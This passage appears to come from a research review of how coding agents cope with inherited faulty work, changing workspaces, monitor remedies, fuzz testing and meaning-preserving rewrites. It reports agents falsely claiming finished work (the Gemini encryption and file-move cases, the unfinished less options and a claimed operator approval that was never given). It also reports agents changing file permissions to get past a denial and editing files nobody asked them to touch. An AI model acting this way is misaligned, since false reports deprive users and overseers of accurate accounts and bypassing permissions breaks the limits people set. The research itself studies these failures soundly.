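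To create these states, the researchers had three open models attempt the original tasks. They kept the files from runs in which the agent declared its work complete but the hidden tests failed. Two reviewers then removed attempts that were not serious, as well as tasks whose tests contradicted the request. The next agent received the original request and the modified files but was not told about the earlier attempt. As on the original benchmark, it succeeded only if its final version passed the hidden tests.

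All five agents did much worse when they started from the earlier work than when they started the same tasks from a clean copy, even though the median DeepSWE state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
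| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |

The ranking on DeepSWE also changed. Gemini-3.8-Flash ranked first from a clean start but third with inherited work. The Terminal-Bench figures are less certain because they cover only 21 tasks.

In one task, the earlier agent's version of an encryption package failed 11 hidden tests. Gemini-3.8-Flash had passed all 11 from a clean start. When it inherited the earlier agent's version, it looked at the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. Its final message read, "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

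Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, in which the agent infers what remains to be done from the inherited work instead of the request. In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs on DeepSWE, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents also tended not to change files that the earlier agent had missed, although they often opened them. They changed these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs with inherited work.

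GPT-6-Sol was more critical of earlier work than the other agents. It identified the fault in that work and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, while three other agents each did so in at most two of 30. Finding the fault was often not enough, because the repair failed in all of these runs.

The results agree with those of Gloaguen and colleagues, whose agents often left a wrong fix in place. The agents in both experiments had no warning, but a user returning to unfinished work would often mention what is still wrong. Li and colleagues didn't test whether such a warning helps.

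None of the agents discarded the inherited changes and started again, although the clean-start results suggest that this would usually have been better. Gemini-3.8-Flash, for example, would probably have solved about 72% of the DeepSWE tasks instead of 20%. These results support starting again only when the inherited work is known to be faulty, because every inherited state in the experiment had already failed its tests.

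### Changes while the agent is working

A workspace can also change during a run. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 coding agents on 120 scenarios built from real repository tasks. The scenarios cover 12 kinds of change, including edits by other people, new tool interfaces, revised goals and test results that have become outdated.

In each scenario, the agent works normally up to a chosen point. The researchers save its history, files and tools, then run the agent twice from the saved state. The clean continuation has no change, while the shifted one has a change that matters to the task but leaves a way to complete it. They repeat this at nine points in each scenario, which gives 1,080 pairs per agent.

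A clean continuation succeeds if the agent completes the task, preserves existing behaviour and causes no prohibited side effects. A shifted continuation must meet the requirements that apply after the change and may also need to pass checks on how the agent recovered, such as whether it looked up the current state again. A continuation fails if it fails any check.

For each pair, let $C$ be 1 if the clean continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the same for the shifted one. With $w$ as the weight of the scenario, the share of clean successes that also survive the change is

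$$\text{retention} = \frac{\sum w\,C\,S}{\sum w\,C}$$

The researchers' main measure, the paired success rate, is the share of pairs in which both continuations succeed. The agent also gets credit if it finishes the task before the change is due. The table shows six of the 17 agents.

| Agent | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 20.3% | 30.2% |
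| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 11.3% | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 25.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 7.1% | 34.6% |

Success fell for all 17 agents. Some of the disagreement between matching clean and shifted continuations is due to chance, because the model's text can vary even from the same saved state. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 24.8% of shifted continuations, but about 4 of those percentage points came from pairs in which the clean continuation failed.

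Chance can't explain Astra's low retention, however. If the changes had no effect, the shifted continuation would be another attempt at the same task. Astra's successes come mostly from scenarios it usually solves, so it should repeat at least 67% of those successes, but it repeated only 30.2%. For weaker agents this minimum is too low to be useful, but the fall in their average success still shows that the changes had an effect.

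The stricter rules for shifted continuations make the drop harder to interpret. In a Django scenario, a colleague adds an interface that controls how database changes are combined. The agent uses it at first, then removes it while fixing the original issue. All 39 original tests pass, but the run fails because the colleague's work is gone, and few developers would disagree with that verdict. In a scikit-learn scenario, the original tests also pass, but the run fails partly because the agent didn't look up the task's current evidence again before editing the code, even though a patch made that way may well be correct.

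All 17 agents had a paired success rate of zero on two kinds of change: new tool or session rules, and outdated evidence. The researchers confirmed that every scenario has at least one valid solution, but since even the strongest agent never succeeded on these changes, the checks may require a step that agents had little reason to expect. The fall from 67% to 25% therefore probably reflects both damage to the code and missed procedural steps.

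The GPT and Claude agents did worse with late changes than with early ones. Astra's paired success rate was 20 percentage points lower when the change came at one of the last three points than at one of the first three. Several open models did slightly better with late changes.

### How well the remedies work

The most elaborate remedy is a second model that monitors the agent. In RetryRealistic, once an error appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the run after every step and could send the agent instructions, such as to stop repeating a hopeless call. Before the agent gave its final answer, a program checked whether its main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated simple totals. An earlier version had the second model judge the answer instead, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

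The table compares the monitor with simpler remedies. The tests differ too much to rank the remedies by the size of their effects.

| Remedy | Improvement | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retries (Mazumder and Lia) | The weakest agent passed 10 of 10 timeout scenarios instead of 3 | It still passed only 3 or 4 of 10 with outdated data |
| An instruction to report missing data and never invent it (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% | With partial data it was 40%, compared with 38% before |
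| A second model as monitor (Kaynar and colleagues) | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% | With partial data, fabrication was still 32.1% |
| Identifiers plus a check of the receiving system (Xu) | Duplicate actions fell from 66 to 0 in 100 trials | The software ran at about a seventh of the speed |
| Notice of the change, a fresh look at the state and a cleared history (Huang and colleagues) | Paired success rose by 6.0 to 8.7 points in five coding agents | It was still only 10.9% to 17.5% |

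Retries and monitoring work best when an error is visible. In 224 of 324 runs with the partial-output fault, the monitor never intervened because no error had appeared. Checking the answer against the tools' output didn't help much, because a total computed from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. The monitor also made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, on top of the agent's 11 steps, and lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers by 5.7 points.

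A coding agent needs information from another source to detect incomplete data, and it often has such a source. For example, if the agent updates only 7 of the 12 calls to `convert`, the test suite should fail as long as it covers at least one of the other 5.

None of these studies made an agent check the state after every action. The closest tests are Xu's check of the receiving system, which resolved every lost reply, and the fresh look at the state in SWE-Shift, which helped much less. Xu's software only had to determine whether a particular action had happened, while an agent in SWE-Shift also has to work out what the new state means for its task.

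For four of the five agents in SWE-Shift, clearing the history helped more than the notice or the fresh state did. The Llama models, however, failed to stop after Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the deletions removed different information. SWE-Shift's agents lost a partly outdated dialogue after receiving the current state, while the Llama models lost the original record of the failure and had only a note in its place.

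A larger token budget does not replace these remedies. Huang and colleagues gave each continuation a budget of one million tokens. Raising it to four million improved paired success by a few points, but raising it again to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

The largest single improvement in RetryRealistic came from letting agents change file permissions, which raised DeepSeek-V4's correct answers after a permission error from 9.7% to 81.9%. Mazumder and Lia would count changing the permission as a failure, because their rules require an agent to report a denied permission and not work around it. The change is a sensible repair if the permission was wrong by accident, but if someone set it to protect the file, the agent has broken a rule to finish its task.

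## Fuzz testing of coding agents and of the programs they write

In fuzz testing, or fuzzing, a program generates many odd inputs, and the tester investigates the ones that cause trouble. With fault injection, by contrast, the tester has to decide in advance what will go wrong. Testers can fuzz a coding agent by giving it unusual tasks, and they can also fuzz the programs it writes.

### Random input and a simple oracle

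Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So published the original fuzzing study in 1990. They tested Unix utilities, small command-line programs for tasks such as searching text and listing files. The method is to send random data to a program and count a failure only if the program crashes or hangs (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, 2026).

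Crashes are an easy oracle to use because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For example, a search program shouldn't crash when given a megabyte of random bytes.

A bug in dash, a program that runs shell commands, shows why random data can find errors that ordinary text misses. Dash treats each byte as a number between −128 and 127, and one part of its code used that number as a position in a table. A negative number made dash read outside the table and crash. About half of all random bytes are negative when read this way, while plain English text contains none.

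Newer fuzzers choose their inputs less blindly. AFL++, a popular one, randomly changes a few valid examples and records which parts of the program each input reaches. If an input reaches new code, AFL++ keeps it and changes it further.

### Why agents are harder to fuzz

A coding agent accepts any text, so random bytes would probably, at worst, make it ask for clarification. When an agent fails, the run usually looks normal. The agent may delete the wrong file, report that the work is done and exit without an error. A test oracle that checks only for crashes and hangs would miss this failure.

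Unlike the original method, fuzzing agents therefore requires inputs that are tasks an agent would seriously attempt, and an oracle that compares the instructions with the agent's messages and with what happened to the files.

### The Gemini CLI file incident

In July 2025, a product manager who was trying out coding agents asked Gemini CLI to move everything in a folder on his Windows desktop into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He reported the result on GitHub as issue 4586, with the transcript attached. *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) uses the issue as its main example of an agent failure.

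In the transcript excerpt, the user repeats his request to move the files. The agent replies that it seems to have moved them already and that the old folder should now contain only the new one. It lists the old folder only after saying this, and the folder still contains nine items. The agent apologises and tries again to move what is left. Later it says it has lost the files and can't find them, and suggests looking in the Recycle Bin.

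The user believes the files really were lost. According to the AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, he thinks the command to create the new folder failed and the agent carried on as if it had worked, so each file it moved replaced the one before and only the last survived. Slashdot adds that he looked for the new folder on his desktop and couldn't find it.

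His explanation depends on what the Windows `move` command does when the destination doesn't exist. He admitted that he knew almost nothing about the command and had written this part with the help of AI. In a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage mirrors, several commenters disputed it:

- One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name.
- Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder, so nothing would be lost.
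- A third pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, and that no such file appears in the agent's output.

The first two comments contradict each other, and none of the comments is verified. Dai and colleagues call the agent's claim of file loss unsupported and fabricated.

The transcript shows that the agent said the move was complete before checking, and that the folder still had items in it. The user's search suggests that something went missing. It remains disputed whether the agent overwrote the files, moved them somewhere unexpected or left them intact. A list of the files on the disk before and after each command would have settled the question.

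### How ABTest turns reports into tests

ABTest is a fuzzer for coding agents that starts from reports like this one. It works in five steps:

1. The researchers collected 400 GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI from July 2025 to January 2026. They gave priority to bugs that the developers had confirmed or fixed, and to reports with other strong evidence. They left out complaints about matters such as billing and logins.
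2. They divided the reports into two kinds of building block. An interaction pattern is a general workflow, such as running a command, seeing it fail, correcting something and running it again. An action type is a particular operation that an agent may get wrong, such as moving files. The 400 reports gave 47 patterns and 128 action types.
3. A language model considered the possible pairs of a pattern and an action type, of which there are 6,016. It kept 647 pairs in which the action fits into the workflow, the steps make sense together and a failure would leave visible evidence.
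4. A language model then turned each pair into a series of instructions for a real repository, Click, which is a Python library for building command-line programs. The agent received the instructions one at a time in a single session, with a fresh copy of the repository for each case.
5. Automatic checks looked for runs in which the agent's actions or messages didn't fit the instructions, or in which unexpected files had changed. Two of the researchers then reviewed every flagged run.

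Dai and colleagues give two reasons for not simply repeating the original reports. A report usually describes the moment of failure but not all the steps that led to it, and an exact repeat would test only one set of files and folders.

In ABTest, as in the original kind of fuzzing, the result of one run doesn't influence the choice of the next test, whereas in AFL++ it does.

### A rollback test

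One of the 647 pairs combines a workflow that leaves partial results behind with the action of rolling back, or undoing, a change. The resulting test has six instructions:

1. Run the tests in `tests/test_types.py`.
2. Generate a test report and a coverage report, which records how much of the code the tests executed.
3. Check that both files exist.
4. Check that the test report contains results.
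5. Undo the test output by deleting the test report.
6. Check that the coverage report still exists.

In the run that Dai and colleagues describe, the agent deleted the test report at step 5. It then reran the tests with the same reporting options, which recreated the report. It also tried to edit `tests/test_utils.py`, which none of the instructions mention, but the edit failed because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. The trace lists this file among the unexpected changes, although the only edit it describes is the failed one.

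Nothing crashed, and the check in step 6 would pass because the coverage report still existed. The tester can see the problem only by comparing the files with the expected result. The test case lists the coverage report as the only new file that should remain, so a program can detect that the test report has reappeared.

### What ABTest found

The researchers ran all 647 cases once with each of five combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,235 runs. The table shows how many anomalies the automatic checks flagged and how many the reviewers confirmed.

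| Model and agent | Confirmed, of those flagged | Share confirmed | Minor | Missing outcome | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | 175 of 327 | 53.5% | 102 | 10 | 63 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in Codex CLI | 166 of 277 | 59.9% | 107 | 41 | 18 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku in Claude Code | 119 of 259 | 45.9% | 81 | 15 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini in Codex CLI | 95 of 334 | 28.4% | 46 | 41 | 8 |
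| Claude 3.5 Haiku in Claude Code | 87 of 376 | 23.1% | 32 | 33 | 22 |
| All five | 642 of 1,573 | 40.8% | 368 | 140 | 134 |

Critical anomalies include actions that exceed the limits of the task. In the "missing outcome" category, the agent fails to produce a required file or finish the work. Minor anomalies, which make up 57% of the total, are less serious departures from the instructions.

The runs cost just over $2,100, or about 65 cents each. The review probably cost more, since the two reviewers also had to examine and dismiss 931 false alarms.

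The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku tended to do too much. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, added extra helper files and kept working after a run had gone off course. GPT-4o-mini more often stopped before reaching the required result, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to present partial or failed work as complete.

In both Codex CLI and Claude Code, the newer model had more confirmed anomalies than the older one, but this doesn't show that newer models are less robust. ABTest discards runs that end early because they provide too little evidence, so a model that often stops early has fewer chances to show an anomaly. The reviewers also examined only flagged runs, so the number of anomalies the checks missed is unknown. Both limits also apply to the high count for Gemini CLI.

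Most anomalies occurred with only one of the two models in a scaffold. The two Codex models shared 28 anomalies of the same severity, and the two Claude models shared 9. Dai and colleagues conclude that most anomalies depend on the model, but with only one run per case, some of the differences may be due to chance. If each model's anomalies had fallen on random cases, the Codex models would have shared about 10 and the Claude models about 6, so some cases are probably difficult for both models in a scaffold. When the researchers reran the cases with critical anomalies, more than 90% of the anomalies recurred.

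Conflicting instructions about the agent's output produced the most confirmed anomalies of any action type (19), followed by detailed logging that must not reveal sensitive values (17) and saving a result without overwriting an existing file (14). Among interaction patterns, requiring the agent to check its result against stated limits and output only "pass" or "fail" produced the most anomalies (23).

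However, the published counts for interaction patterns don't add up to the total of 642 anomalies. The top ten patterns account for 154 anomalies and the tenth has 8, so the other 37 can have at most 8 each. That gives a maximum of 450, so the counts must leave some anomalies out.

The results show that the method can find misbehaviour that a crash detector would miss. They are a poor guide to how often today's leading models misbehave, because all the models were small or old, partly to limit the cost, and all the cases used one repository.

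### Fuzzing programs that agents wrote

The original oracle works again when the target is a finished program instead of an agent. Shafique and colleagues used it to compare agent-written programs with human-written ones.

Claude Code, running mainly on Opus 4.8, wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities in C, ranging from about 400 to nearly 20,000 lines of code. The agents worked from the manuals and could use publicly available tests, but they weren't allowed to read or run the existing programs. Separate agents turned the manual into a list of features and tests, designed the program, wrote it and audited it. A human operator decided what to do when the manual was unclear.

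The researchers then fuzzed each new program and the latest human-written version in the same way, using AFL++ and updated versions of the original fuzzing tools with 4,280 random inputs of up to 100 megabytes. They traced each failure to a line of code and counted each bug once, however many inputs triggered it.

| Program | Purpose | Human-written version | Agent-written version |
|---|---|---|---|
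| tnftp | Transfers files | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| less | Shows text one page at a time | 3 crashes | None |
| dash | Runs shell commands | 2 crashes | None |
| tac | Prints lines in reverse order | 1 crash, 1 hang | None |
| ptx | Builds an index of words in context | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| make | Builds software | 1 crash | None |
| grep | Searches text | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| dc | Calculates | 1 hang | 1 hang |
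| cat | Prints files | None | None |
| strings | Finds text in binary files | None | None |

Eight of the ten human-written programs failed at least once, compared with four of the ten agent-written ones. In total, the human-written versions had 19 failures and the agent-written versions had 5.

Some of these failures came from existing libraries that both versions use, such as the GNU library for matching text patterns. Without those failures, the totals are 13 for the human-written code and 2 for the agent-written code.

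The original random-input tools found 11 of the 24 failures and AFL++ found 17, with four in common. Three of the seven failures that only the original tools found were in `less`, which AFL++ couldn't test.

In several cases the agent-written program had a better design. For example, the human-written version of make crashed when a macro (a named piece of text that make replaces with its value) referred to itself indirectly. It kept expanding the macro until it ran out of memory for nested calls. The agent-written version limited nesting, so it stopped and reported an error.

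In other cases the agent-written program avoided a crash by doing less. The human-written tnftp accepts accented letters and other non-English characters at its prompt, and a faulty library crashed on one of them. The agent-written version silently discards all such characters, so it never reaches the fault. Under the crash-or-hang oracle this counts as a success, even though users can't type a file name that contains an accent.

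Hangs accounted for 3 of the 5 failures in the agent-written programs and 4 of the 19 in the human-written ones, so Shafique and colleagues' statement that the agent-written code was more likely to hang is true only as a share of failures. One hang in the agent-written ptx does show a real weakness. The program took more than ten minutes to process a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks, because its running time grows with the square of the file size. On an ordinary 100-megabyte file it took about ten minutes, while the human-written version took 15 seconds.

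### How far the comparison goes

A program that did nothing would never crash, so fuzzing must be combined with tests of whether the program works. The agent-written make passed all the tests the agents had generated and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel. Repairing it took about another week.

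Ten programs are also a small sample. Only the human-written version failed in four of them, and there were no programs where only the agent-written version failed. If the two versions were equally likely to be the one that failed, there would still be a one in eight chance that the four failures were all in human-written versions or all in agent-written versions.

The programs are well known, and the model may have learned something about their code in training, although the researchers noticed no similarities. They also supervised the agents closely and gave them detailed rules for secure programming, so the results don't apply to a program produced from a single short prompt. Shafique and colleagues cite SecureVibeBench, a test of patches to existing programs. In that test, only 23.8% of the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure.

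### A robust agent and a robust program

An agent's robustness concerns the requests, files and tool results it receives while it works, whereas a program's robustness concerns the input it receives after the agent has finished. The study of Linux utilities includes one example in which the agent did well but the program did badly, and another in which the reverse happened.

| | Agent's behaviour | Finished program |
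|---|---|---|
| ptx | Noticed a conflict in a later request and asked the operator | Hung on a large file without line breaks |
| less | Left features unfinished that the tests and audits treated as complete | Had no crashes or hangs |

The researchers asked an agent to replace the pattern-matching library in ptx with a safer one. The agent made the change in about 15 minutes, noticed that two of the program's options needed syntax the new library doesn't support, and rightly asked the operator what to do. But agents had also written the slow code that made ptx hang.

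When writing `less`, the agents added code to read eleven command-line options but never made the options do anything. Four rounds of audits failed to catch the omission, as did a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. More generally, agents declared features complete when they were only partly written, or claimed that the operator had agreed to leave them out when he hadn't. These false reports resemble Gemini CLI's claim that it had already moved the files. Yet fuzzing found no failures in the agent-written `less` and three crashes in the human-written version.

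The unused options are also a defect in the program, but a fuzzer cannot detect them. A fuzzer for programs does not normally reveal a missing dependency either, because the tester has to get the program running before fuzzing it.

A team therefore cannot infer one kind of robustness from the other. Tests like ABTest's show how an agent behaves during a task, but they need human reviewers. Fuzzing the finished program is easier to automate, and Shafique and colleagues recommend making it part of the agents' normal workflow. They barred their own agents from fuzzing only to keep the final comparison independent. Someone still has to check the reported hangs, since a program may only be slow. The hang in dc, for example, was a calculation whose result is hundreds of thousands of digits long, and it should eventually finish if the computer has enough memory.

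## Changes of wording and code that should make no difference

Two developers may ask a coding agent for the same thing in different words, or keep the same program in files that look different. The agent should do equally well for both developers, and if it does, it is invariant to these differences. Unlike the faulty requests and damaged workspaces described earlier, all the inputs in this section are valid, so the agent doesn't need to question or repair them.

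### Checking one result against another

Testers can check invariance with metamorphic testing. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) credits Chen, Cheung and Yiu with introducing the method in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two towns on a map of two-way roads. The tester may not know the right distance, but it has to be the same in both directions. If the program gives 412 km one way and 415 km the other, at least one answer is wrong. The test doesn't show which one, and it misses any error that affects both answers equally.

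The rule that links the two results is called a metamorphic relation. A coding agent's results vary between runs, so the relation applies to its success rate on a task, which should stay the same when only the appearance of the task changes. SWE-bench tasks come with tests that check each patch, which makes the comparison easier, but a tester could also do without them by giving the two patched programs the same inputs and looking for differences.

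### Rewriting a repository without changing what it does

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on rewritten repositories. They call a change to a program semantics-preserving if, for every input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same error as the old one, has the same side effects, and stops only when the old one does.

The researchers wrote 14 such transformations for Python. Three of them can be shown on this function:

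```python
def charge(prices, member):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    if member:
        return total * 0.9
    else:
        return total
```

One transformation swaps the two branches of an `if` statement and negates the condition:

```python
    if not (member):
        return total
    else:
        return total * 0.9
```

Another replaces a `for` loop with the steps that Python carries out behind the scenes (slightly simplified here):

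```python
    it = iter(prices)
    while True:
        try:
            price = next(it)
        except StopIteration:
            break
        total += price
```

A third plants a decoy. If the bug report mentions the message "invalid coupon", the transformation adds a line with that text to functions that may have nothing to do with coupons:

```python
    note = "invalid coupon"
    total = 0
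```

The program never uses `note`, but an agent that searches the repository for "invalid coupon" will find this line among the results.

Rules for changing code without affecting its behaviour are harder to write for a whole repository than for one function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is safe for numbers but not for text, where it can turn "ab" into "ba", so the researchers' software swaps the two only if an analysis of the code establishes their types. Adding code that never runs can also change behaviour, because some programs inspect their own variables or methods. If the software can't establish that a change is safe, it leaves the code unchanged.

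To check the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one separately, wherever it could be used, in three projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (a checker for database queries) and xarray (labelled arrays). They then ran the projects' tests, almost 43,000 in total, and every test gave the same result as before.

This is good evidence, though tests can't cover every input. The researchers also didn't rerun the tests on the rewritten repositories they gave the agents, which combined several transformations and mostly came from other projects. They reason that a series of harmless changes is itself harmless. If the changes did break something in a rare case, the resulting failure would be wrongly attributed to the agent.

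### How the experiment chose the changes

A program called the variant sampler produced 20 rewritten versions of each repository. For each version it made these random choices:

1. It picked three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each transformation, it drew a probability between 0 and 1 and included each source file with that probability. It always included the files that the developers had edited to fix the bug, and it never touched the test files.
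3. In each included file, it rewrote 70% of the places where the transformation fitted.
4. For the two transformations that plant decoys, it chose up to five search terms from the bug report and up to ten files for each.

The typical version had changes to about 7% of its lines. The decoys had to be limited because agents that saw too many often noticed the tampering and restored the original files from the Git history.

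Because the sampler doesn't search for changes that make the agent fail, Mahmud and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the damage such changes can do. The results are not a lower bound for ordinary differences in style, however, because no developer would plant decoys and ordinary refactoring doesn't always touch the files that contain the bug.

The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them on two scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is the command line, and OpenCode, which has 13 tools and can hand work to subagents. Each of the eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task 20 times in its original form and once in each of the 20 rewritten versions, for 17,280 runs in all. The researchers ran each agent only once per rewritten version because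 using a new version for each run averages out random variation in the rewriting as well as in the agent's behavior.

### Small average losses and an unstable ranking

Across the two benchmarks, the average resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and six of these falls were statistically significant. If the rewriting had no effect, about one of the 16 results would be significant by chance, so the effect is real but mostly small. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, for Opus 4.5 on mini-SWE-agent with the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

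The models whose scores fell least with one scaffold often had the largest drops with the other. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE-agent and only 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost the most of the four with mini-SWE-agent but the least with OpenCode. The researchers call this a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase. On average, the models lost less with the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent (1.3 points against 1.9 on Verified, and 1.9 against 3.7 on Pro).

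A few tasks strongly influence these averages. Three of the 26 Pro tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point loss, and its success on one of them fell by 50 points. On the other 23, Opus lost roughly 2.5 points on average. On a task from the plotting library seaborn, by contrast, MiniMax on OpenCode did 55 points better after the rewriting, and Qwen on mini-SWE-agent 35 points better. Without this task, MiniMax's loss would be about 2.6 points instead of 0.5, and Qwen's 1.5 instead of 0.2. Some of the jaggedness therefore depends on which tasks were sampled.

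Twenty runs of each kind can detect a change on an individual task only if it is about 25 points or more. Of the 432 combinations of task and agent, 14 showed a significant change, which is no more than chance could produce. But two tasks stand out, one from the web browser qutebrowser and one from the automation tool Ansible, because seven of the eight agents did worse on them.

Almost none of this would have been visible on a leaderboard. The four models ranked in the same order by resolve rate in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark. In the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places.

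### The extra work behind a success

Rewriting a task can make it more expensive even when the agent still solves it. Mahmud and colleagues compared only successful runs, so that long failures could not distort the figures. On SWE-bench Verified, rewriting raised the cost for all eight agents, by 4.0% to 22.9%. The number of steps rose by at most 9.9%, so the extra cost came mostly from agents reading more text at each step. On SWE-bench Pro, the cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% on OpenCode and hardly changed on mini-SWE-agent.

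Opus on mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, took about a fifth fewer steps on the rewritten Verified tasks but wrote more than twice as much per step, and its total cost rose by 4.0%. The step count alone would have made the rewritten code look easier.

The researchers also read 20 trajectories to see how the changes interfered:

- **Misleading searches:** Opus searched for a term from the bug report in Open Library's code, and several of the results were decoys.
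- **Blaming the wrong code:** One transformation splits a piece of text in two, so that `"page not found"` might become `"page no" + "t found"`. When a test failed in pytest, Kimi attributed the failure to such a split, decided that its own edit was not at fault, and submitted an incorrect patch.
- **Unrequested tidying:** Opus simplified some of the rewritten code in qutebrowser while fixing the bug, which made its patch larger and riskier.
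- **Undoing the changes:** MiniMax found the rewriting in qutebrowser's commit history and restored the original code before making its fix. Such a run tells us little about invariance.

### Ordinary refactoring

When developers refactor code without changing its behaviour, they usually try to make it clearer. Drăgoi tested more natural changes on 25 tasks from two Java projects. A language model suggested plausible new names for about 900 classes, methods and variables per task, and software applied them to the code, the tests and the request. A second version of each task added changes to the control flow, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and a third also shuffled the order of the methods in each class. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.1-codex) attempted the original and each changed version ten times.

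The average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points for Claude Code and changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points for Codex. None of these differences was significant in a paired comparison. Repeated runs of the same task varied more, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Most of the variation came from a few runs in which the code didn't compile. Among runs that compiled, every average was within 0.3 points of the original.

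Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Drăgoi also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are precise enough to rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of 2.5 points, the test ruled out a larger difference on 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex, and was inconclusive on the rest.

Both agents read about 15% more lines when all three kinds of change were present, although the evidence is weak. Claude Code also did slightly better on these versions than on the originals, according to a rank-based test. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code makes the agent read more and rely less on memory.

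These results look more favourable than those of Mahmud and colleagues, partly because the changes were milder, with sensible names and no decoys. The scoring was also more lenient, because Drăgoi recorded the share of tests that passed. A patch that failed 5 of 200 tests scored 97.5, whereas SWE-bench would count it as a failure. A small drop in the number of fully correct patches could therefore go unnoticed.

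Natural changes can still make agents less successful. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) collected common refactorings from real commits to C and C++ projects, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. Agents found known flaws considerably less often in the refactored programs than in the original code. For the agent they studied most closely, the loss was larger than with artificial changes, and more computation didn't close the gap. Finding a flaw may depend more on following data through the code than fixing a described bug does, so the effect may differ in size on ordinary programming tasks.

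### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues found that many general-purpose agents did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. For code, the size of this effect depends heavily on whether the tester picks rewordings at random or searches for ones that lower performance.

In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings that keep a request's meaning but cause coding systems to write incorrect code. They tested three systems in which one agent plans a program and another writes it. The tasks were mostly short, self-contained functions. The systems ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which are now old. GPT-4o reworded the requests by rephrasing a sentence, splitting one into two, merging two into one or adding a sentence. In one example, a system wrote correct code for "return the n-th Fibonacci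 number" but not for "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence".

The search started from requests that the system could solve. If a rewording lowered the success rate or altered the plan, the search kept it for further changes. A reworded request counted as a failure when all ten attempts at it were wrong. By this measure, the systems failed between 7.9% and 83.3% of the tasks they had originally solved. The highest figure comes from a set of competition problems, where one system's pass@10 fell from 15.2% to 2.4%.

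These figures show that harmful wordings exist, but not how often a user would come across one. Chance also inflates them for hard tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task fails ten attempts in a row 11% of the time. If the search tries ten rewordings that make no difference, with ten attempts each, there is a 68% chance that at least one will fail every attempt and look harmful.

Reviewers judged that 99.2% of 500 random rewordings kept the meaning. The share may be lower among the recorded failures, because a search for harmful rewordings tends to pick out the few that changed the task.

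The researchers examined 150 failures and attributed 75.3% to the step between the planner and the coder. In one task, the system had to "remove all duplicates" from a list, which here meant deleting every copy of any number that occurs more than once. The planner repeated the phrase without explaining it, and the coder kept one copy of each number. A single agent that reads the original request doesn't have this weakness.

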